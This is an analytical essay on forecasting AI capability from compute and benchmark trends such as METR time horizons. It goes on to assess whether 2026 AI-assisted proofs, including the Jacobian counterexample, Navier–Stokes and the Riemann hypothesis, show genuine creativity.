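Extrapolators argue that a cost trend can be regular even when inventions aren't, because many small improvements average out. Suppose engineers try 100 small changes a year, each with an even chance of cutting the cost by 0.2 percent. The cost falls by an average of 10 percent a year, with a typical deviation of only 1 percentage point. If everything depends on one idea with an even chance of cutting the cost by 20 percent, the average is the same but the typical deviation is 10 points. Way and colleagues likewise consider the costs of solar, wind and batteries predictable, even though the innovations behind them are not.

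The price of solar modules follows a steady trend over a decade or more, but not from year to year. The typical yearly shock to the price is about 15 percent, larger than the average yearly fall. Part of that comes from shortages and changes in demand, which have little to do with invention. Many small inventions may well produce the trend, but it takes about nine years to stand out clearly from the shocks. Transistor costs fell so fast that one year was usually enough to see the trend.

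### Were the trends selected afterwards?

Critics answer that people notice a long trend only after it has lasted. The data sets do have this problem. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find but required at least ten years of prices and production figures, so an invention that failed after five years could not be included. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. They decided which to drop using the complete series, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Anyone choosing technologies without hindsight should therefore expect somewhat larger errors than Farmer and Lafond found.

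Nuclear power was among the 13. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Way and colleagues believe that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

Selection doesn't explain the whole record, though. Each test forecast used only earlier prices, and solar power already had a long history of falling costs when Nagy and colleagues forecast its price in 2025. The growth of AI training compute is also an established trend, so someone who extends it today isn't choosing it with hindsight. The tests suggest that they can expect to be roughly right for some years, with errors that grow in a known way.

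### Technologies that do not yet exist

The critics have a stronger case when they say that a cost curve can't be used to forecast a technology nobody has built. Way and colleagues accept that their method needs historical data. A short history also makes forecasting harder. Their forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate than those for solar power, and *The structure of technological learning* (2026) gives one reason. A forecaster has to decide whether making one type of electrolyser lowers the cost of other types, and whether experience in one country lowers costs in another, and these decisions can change the forecast.

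People who try to pick new technologies without trend data often do badly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged the lists of breakthrough technologies in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* to be poor forecasts, and suggested that forecasters instead watch for rapid improvement in existing components.

However, a performance trend can continue after the technology behind it is replaced. The number of calculations a dollar could buy kept rising as engineers replaced mechanical relays with vacuum tubes, vacuum tubes with transistors, and separate transistors with chips. Someone who extended that trend in 1935 would have forecast some of the gains from the transistor without foreseeing the transistor itself. Their forecast would probably have been too low, since computing improved faster than exponentially over the long run.

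That forecast was possible because a calculation in 1935 was the same as a calculation today. Farmer and Lafond call the lack of such constant units a "ubiquitous problem" in forecasting, and give the example of television sets, which have improved so much that the price of one set means little. Forecasters can project the price of a calculation even when it depends on inventions not yet made, but they have no equally stable unit for the ability to make discoveries.

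## How closely AI capability has followed compute

AI researchers have had some success in building a unit of ability that stays the same from year to year. To forecast ability from compute, they also need the two to move together, which depends on several steps. More compute should lower a model's prediction error, lower error should raise its test scores, and higher scores should mean that the model does more useful work.

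### From compute to prediction error

This first link, from compute to AI capability, has been the most reliable. The Chinchilla result is evidence for it. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error by extrapolating from models trained with 10,000 times less compute.

But the link between compute and error in predicting text now covers less of what developers do. After training a model to predict text, they train it further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. This second phase doesn't aim to reduce prediction error, which can rise while the model becomes more useful.

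### From prediction error to test scores

Researchers first worried that abilities would appear suddenly as models grew. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did well, with little gradual improvement between them. Models in the GPT-3 family, for instance, failed at simple arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them from a smooth fall in error.

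A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that the scoring method had produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and scores only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right is p, the chance of scoring is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the chance of scoring rises from about 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the improvement looked gradual. This only partly helps a forecaster, because people who use a model for arithmetic usually need the exact answer.

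In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI measured how well AI models' test scores could be forecast from training compute. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts of the average score on a collection of hard tasks were off by about 6 percentage points. His forecasts for single tasks were less accurate, with a typical error of 18 points.

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues explained more of the failures with a study of multiple-choice tests. A scaling law can predict how much probability a model will give to the right answer, but the model's score also depends on how much it gives to each of the wrong answers. If the right answer's probability rises from 10 to 30 percent while one wrong answer's rises from 5 to 35 percent, the model has improved at predicting text but now gets the question wrong.

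Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University reanalyzed published data and found that task scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. In one case, Jacob Springer and colleagues found that extra pre-training lowered a model's scores. They trained two versions of a small open model to follow instructions, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The second version had used 30 percent more compute but scored over 2 percent lower on several standard tests.

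Most of these studies used small models, and developers with more data may forecast their own test scores better than outsiders can. But none of the studies allowed for the largest departure from trend so far, when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as the one for other models. Three of its four measures sped up this way: a broad index of capabilities, time horizons and a combined mathematics index. The fourth showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't directed reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

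No one could have used a scaling law fitted to text prediction in 2023 to forecast that jump. The jump also didn't come from larger training runs alone. Redwood Research noted in August 2025 that developers had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without a very large jump in capability that year.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon has been the best-known measure of AI ability since 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates it.

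1. METR writes software tasks that a program can mark automatically. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them, from looking up a fact to training a classifier.
2. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
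3. Each AI attempts every task several times without help. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

5. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β.

A two-hour horizon therefore means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take people two hours, not that it can do everything a person can do in two hours. If β is 0.6, the same AI reaches 80 percent success only on tasks that take people about 24 minutes.

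GPT-2's time horizon was about 2 seconds in 2019, GPT-4's was about 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o3's was about 2 hours in 2025. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the combined set, or tenfold growth a year.

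Estimates of individual models' time horizons have become very uncertain. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is so wide because the model had succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks. There is also little human data for tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest.

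ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

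If METR's engineers were all twice as slow as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between last year's horizon and this year's would be unchanged. An error that grew with the length of the task would change that ratio, and so the doubling time. Suppose METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, so that a typical engineer would take the measured time on a one-minute task but twice the measured time on an eight-hour one. An AI whose measured horizon rose from one minute to eight hours would then have gone through 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be 6.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

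Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their result mostly affects how impressive the progress of 2023 and 2024 looks.

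### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's tasks are nearly all software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that also covered other abilities and went back further. This is difficult because a single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much better, and two strong models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test.

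To get round this, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the parameter *a* controls how quickly scores rise around that point. The formula can compare two models that share no benchmarks if other models' scores link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of the resulting capability estimates.

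The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5, at 2.65. Continuing the line for three years gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. To make this easier to picture, Ho and colleagues related the scale to METR's horizons, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They report a forecast of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 hours for 4.5, so they seem to have counted weeks of 168 hours and rounded the score down. At 40 hours a week, one person would need more than a year to work that many hours. An error of only 0.1 in the score also changes the horizon by about 45 percent.

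Ho and colleagues call this a naive forecast, partly because it ignores what drives the trend. After one year, progress has been at least as fast as predicted. But the conversion to hours was fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most, and the forecast applies it to tasks hundreds of times longer.

### Exponential growth or levelling off?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to METR's horizons. This kind of curve starts out exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, and its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

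That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Under Ge and colleagues' method, an error of an hour on a recent model outweighs a hundredfold error on GPT-2, so the S-curve could closely follow the last few points. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a forecast of their own.

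Their simplest curve failed almost immediately. It was a logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025, when the best time horizons were about two hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one implied a ceiling of around four hours. By early March 2026, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an error range that started above 5. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but that can't account for most of the difference.

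We can't conclude that growth will stay exponential, because another S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling could also fit the data. For example, a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months would at first grow at almost the same pace as one following an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Years from the start | Exponential (hours) | Levelling off at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
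| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 96 | 89 |
| 2 | 768 | 437 |
| 3 | 6,144 | 861 |

The curves differ by 8 percent after one year, while the measured range for a single model has spanned a factor of twelve. They differ sevenfold after three years, but a forecaster has to choose between them before then.

To choose among eight curves, Epoch AI fitted each to the data up to some date and checked its predictions for the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the three measures that had sped up. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The candidates ranged from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. None of the eight levelled off, so the comparison doesn't directly test Ge and colleagues' hypothesis.

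Whether capability is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. If so, stretching or squeezing the scale would keep the models in the same order but could turn a straight line into one that curves up or down. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a particular formula for scores, and METR avoids it by measuring in hours. METR's answer is better because hours are at least units that people care about, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that hours don't measure difficulty evenly.

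Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a slowdown. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, text training and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Their fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 for text training and June 2026 for reasoning. A product of several S-curves can look exponential for years if a new one starts whenever an old one flattens. Under this model, anyone who extends the exponential is predicting that another breakthrough will come by the time the current curves flatten.

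Moore's law continued this way for decades, with chip progress combining hundreds of technologies. Ge and colleagues explain the recent AI trend with just two, which is more worrying for forecasters. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but a curve that had recently passed its inflection point would still be rising steeply.

### Is it compute or the calendar?

Nearly all these trends show ability against release date. A compute forecaster needs ability to depend on compute. As with Moore's law and Wright's law, steady growth makes the two kinds of trend hard to tell apart. Suppose the time horizon H depends on training compute C, and compute grows exponentially with time:

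log H = a + s × log C

log C = b + g × t

Putting the second equation into the first gives

log H = (a + s × b) + (s × g) × t

This is a straight line in time, so forecasts based on the date and on compute will agree as long as compute stays on its trend. We could distinguish the two only with models that depart from that trend.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026 and found seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026.

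As Costa says, a smooth line through seven points can't show whether compute, methods, data, effort at inference or the test itself caused the improvement. The missing figures also aren't missing at random, because companies decide whether to disclose compute, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it may skip some releases for lack of capacity. The sample was chosen for the audit and isn't exhaustive, so a few more pairs must exist. Running METR's tasks on a couple of dozen of the open models would help more than fitting another curve to the same points.

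METR's test has also changed. Using seven systems tested on both the old and new versions, Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 2.3-fold growth on the new one. This would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months with no change in the models. The 95 percent range is wide, and its lower end is close to no effect. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. The papers that check or refit the horizon trend mostly reuse METR's data, so they can reveal mistakes in its analysis but can't substitute for results from a second set of tasks.

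The limited evidence suggests that training compute explains less of the progress in AI capability than the smooth trends imply. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is a full year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5, although it probably took less compute to train. A forecast based on training compute alone would therefore probably have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, while one based on release dates would have ranked it higher.

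The length of tasks AI can complete, called its time horizon, has been growing faster. Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the long-run rate of 3.3-fold a year means that horizons rise as compute to the power of 0.8. At the latest rate, about tenfold a year, the power is 1.5. Compute growth hasn't sped up to match, so either the relation between compute and ability has changed or the tests have.

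A defender of compute-based forecasts could reply that total compute is the wrong quantity to track. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that the faster trend would last only until reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer that devotes 1 percent of this spending to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold and barely change the total, but it can't do so many times. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as compute overall. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures haven't shown one so far, and AI's own contribution to research could delay it.

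Whether forecasters use compute or the calendar will matter most if spending stops growing so fast. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a paper on this question by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and METR's Joel Becker. They assumed that better methods come partly from compute spent on experiments, so horizons should grow in proportion to the growth of compute. They found that, under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent success seven years later than the calendar trend implies. Their assumption rules out AI speeding up AI research without more compute, which METR now thinks is happening at Anthropic. The seven years is therefore better read as a measure of how much the compute and calendar approaches differ than as a forecast.

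When the same developer trains two models with the same methods, the one trained with more compute is usually better. Over several years, compute has predicted capability mainly because people kept finding better methods as compute grew, and the date tracks those improvements in methods just as well as compute does.

### From test scores to useful work

The weakest link between computing power and useful AI work is the step from benchmark scores to practical use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a standard software benchmark. The code worked, but it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the automatic tests didn't check.

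METR's November update tried to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found the designs borderline useful at best. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

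The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A computer can score a proof or a program in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. Developers therefore train models most on tasks that are quick to check, and most benchmarks use such tasks for the same reason. A 12-hour horizon on these tasks doesn't establish a horizon of even one hour on the rest of a researcher's job.

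Scores still carry over to some real work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was small and covered only one task. Timing the script shows immediately whether a change worked, and AI is already strong at work that can be checked this quickly.

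The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most direct comparison between benchmarks and work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was larger for the best models available on 1 September, where benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's figures and about 9 on Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

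Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison. The benchmark horizons were converted from the index, not measured, and the conversion introduces error. But a 33-fold error would be far larger than any in the fit between the two scales.

Critics also point out that some tasks in real work are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an AI must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With the β of 0.6 used above, this makes its 80 percent horizon a fifth as long. If 20 percent are impossible, it has no 80 percent horizon. But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth, so it doesn't explain Naam's finding about the trend. That finding comes from four months at one company,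 which is a short time to measure a trend.

Benchmark times come from people who are new to the task, but staff at OpenAI may have judged tasks by how long they would take themselves, which would explain part of the gap. METR's original 2025 study found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, an hour of work on METR's scale would be perhaps 3 to 12 minutes for OpenAI staff. That could account for much of a 33-fold gap without either figure being wrong. It would also mean that AI is further from replacing an experienced employee than the benchmark horizon suggests.

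The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case figures from those two companies don't represent the best AI. Naam's comparison contains hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the gap is smaller at Anthropic.

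## Whether AI systems built by scaling have created new knowledge

Deutsch claims that more compute can't supply creativity. Test scores can't settle whether he is right, because whoever wrote the test already knew the answers. In 2026, however, AI systems solved several problems whose answers nobody knew. His claim looks weaker if systems built largely by scaling have created new knowledge, but it stands if their results are of another kind, such as the outcome of a long search through existing ideas.

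These systems depend on methods people designed as well as on compute, including the transformer, reinforcement learning and the software that lets thousands of agents work together. But nobody built a theory of creativity into them, and Deutsch says no such theory exists. If the systems are creative anyway, that seriously weakens his argument, however much of their improvement came from better methods.

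A first proof of an old conjecture is new knowledge in the ordinary sense, since we didn't know before that the conjecture was true. Deutsch is interested in explanatory knowledge, which would include an idea about why the conjecture is true. Whether the 2026 results contain such ideas depends on what was new in each and how much of that people supplied.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule always sends different points to different places when they are close enough together. Keller conjectured that the rule must then do this for points any distance apart, so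 one could always work back from the output to the input.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a rule for three numbers that breaks the conjecture. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude Fable. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends all three of these points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone can check the counterexample with pen and paper. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

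The mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a rule. He explained in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the formulas have degree seven, so about 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel. A general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for the three polynomials in the rule. This is good evidence that Fable didn't just try one formula after another, but it leaves open whether Fable had anything like an idea of why the formula would work.

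Mathematicians soon had such an idea. Multiplying a linear expression L by a quadratic expression Q gives a cubic. Most cubics are a product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been L, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no factor in common and you change them only slightly, you can still tell which factor came from L. This multiplication is therefore locally reversible but three-to-one overall, which is what a counterexample needs. The last step is to restrict the pairs so that they fill an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this step by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

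Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao gave most of that explanation in his post a day or two after the announcement. So Fable contributed an example that nobody had found in 87 years, and the explanation came afterwards.

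### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can develop singularities.

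After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved an easier problem, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the other groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It sent 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, the most popular proof assistant, and verify it.

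The agents relied on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. The official problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, provided the force is smooth. Most experts left the force out because, as Scientific American reports, they assumed it made no difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that they might be able to use the force to make the equations break down.

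Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a method that combined infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved, into a flow that blew up. But the total force on the layers was not smooth, much as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a jagged line. The remaining problem was to find a combination whose total force stays smooth. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex shrinks and stretches while it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become enormous, but they cancel precisely enough to leave only a smooth force.

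Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. That seems right, since they changed how people thought about the problem. But they had been unable to complete the last step, even though they knew the method better than anyone.

It is disputed how much of the route the agents found for themselves. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been pursuing the same approach with Alpöge, using several companies' models, and he alleges that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies that his team prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but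 says it can't rule this out. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

### Why the compute bill is not a forecast

OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote while working on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes' share would be about $6.5 million.

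OpenAI published its token counts and rough cost only after the agents had finished. Forecasting the cost would have required knowing how much work the proof would take, as a codebreaker knows how many keys there are to try. Earlier successes were little help in estimating that work. The Euler problem took about 100 agents 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000 agent-hours, as much as 176 times as many. A forecaster could not have predicted that ratio by comparing the two sets of equations.

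Knowing OpenAI's whole budget wouldn't have let anyone predict which problem it would solve. The company tried the other open Millennium problems in the same week and reported no solutions to them. This doesn't show that those problems are harder, because staff soon moved the agents working on them to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, which they hadn't expected.

Such bills could become useful if developers published many of them, including the cost of failures. A forecaster could then estimate what share of open problems of some kind AI solves for a million dollars, and what share for ten million, which can't be estimated from the price of a single success. This rate forecast would still depend on how similar the remaining problems were to the solved ones.

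### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers at a known average rate. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that their actual count never strays far from the count this rate predicts. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The work took roughly six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

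Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that several checking programs gave the same result, and that the code states the hypothesis correctly and does not exploit any loophole in the software.

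*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each did. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

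The problem is hard because mathematicians recognise repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided the work to a similar situation in the full version. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". As an example, he gave Claude's suggestion to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that convert one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X links for primes up to X, so the primes below a million would need about a thousand links.

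If this account is accurate, Claude contributed a central idea as well as a great deal of work. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason for caution. But he saw the work firsthand, and he gave Claude credit he could have claimed for himself.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have achieved the result alone and that it had so far yielded no new techniques. He also compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he called brute force. He is probably right that an expert was necessary. His other two claims fit Alpöge's letter less well, since a new way to imitate repeated zeros would be a technique, which a brute-force search wouldn't need.

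We know a little about what Claude can do without an expert guiding it. In August, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies tested ideas numerically and reviewed one another's work.

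Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line to 67.2 percent, but didn't prove the hypothesis. It did this mainly by combining several recent papers with one from 2000. According to Anthropic, the decisive step was to treat zeros on the line together with any off it. The work used 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 of what the Navier–Stokes proof used.

### The test that Deutsch accepted

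In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum theory with general relativity. The model could also "tell you its story", including how it found the theory, which problems it had been thinking about and why it decided to work on quantum gravity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* reports that Deutsch agreed this would show general intelligence.

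Although Deutsch had said that nobody can test for AGI as they test software, he accepted a test in which the story matters as much as the physics. In remarks that The Decoder quotes, he said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily "about choosing motivations". On this view, a correct theory wouldn't be enough if the machine had merely followed an instruction.

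The 2026 results don't meet the first part of the test. The nearest attempt is a paper that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted on 25 November after working with GPT-6 Astra. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim judged that it "doesn't even come close". In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he objects that Chandrasekaran assumes a central symmetry of general relativity and doesn't show that any theory satisfies his assumptions.

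Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, of which the paper solves one, avoids seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention seven. He hadn't checked every detail of the agents' work, but other physicists were also unconvinced. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), mentions one who thought the paper made some progress and two who saw little or nothing new.

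The table compares the results with the other two parts, the choice of problem and the story.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who has explained the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Mathew suggested it to Alpöge | Tao and others, within days |
| Zeros on the line | Sumner set the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude found a related result | Claude, in a paper with an appendix on how it got there |
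| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | OpenAI, in a written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge in outline, and others since |
| Quantum gravity paper | Chandrasekaran | Chandrasekaran, without saying which parts Astra did |

Claude's August result comes closest to having a discovery story. Claude wrote an account of its work, and Anthropic published detailed transcripts, so readers can compare the two. This matters because a language model can easily produce a plausible but false account. People also tidy up their discoveries when they describe them, but there is usually no transcript to check them against.

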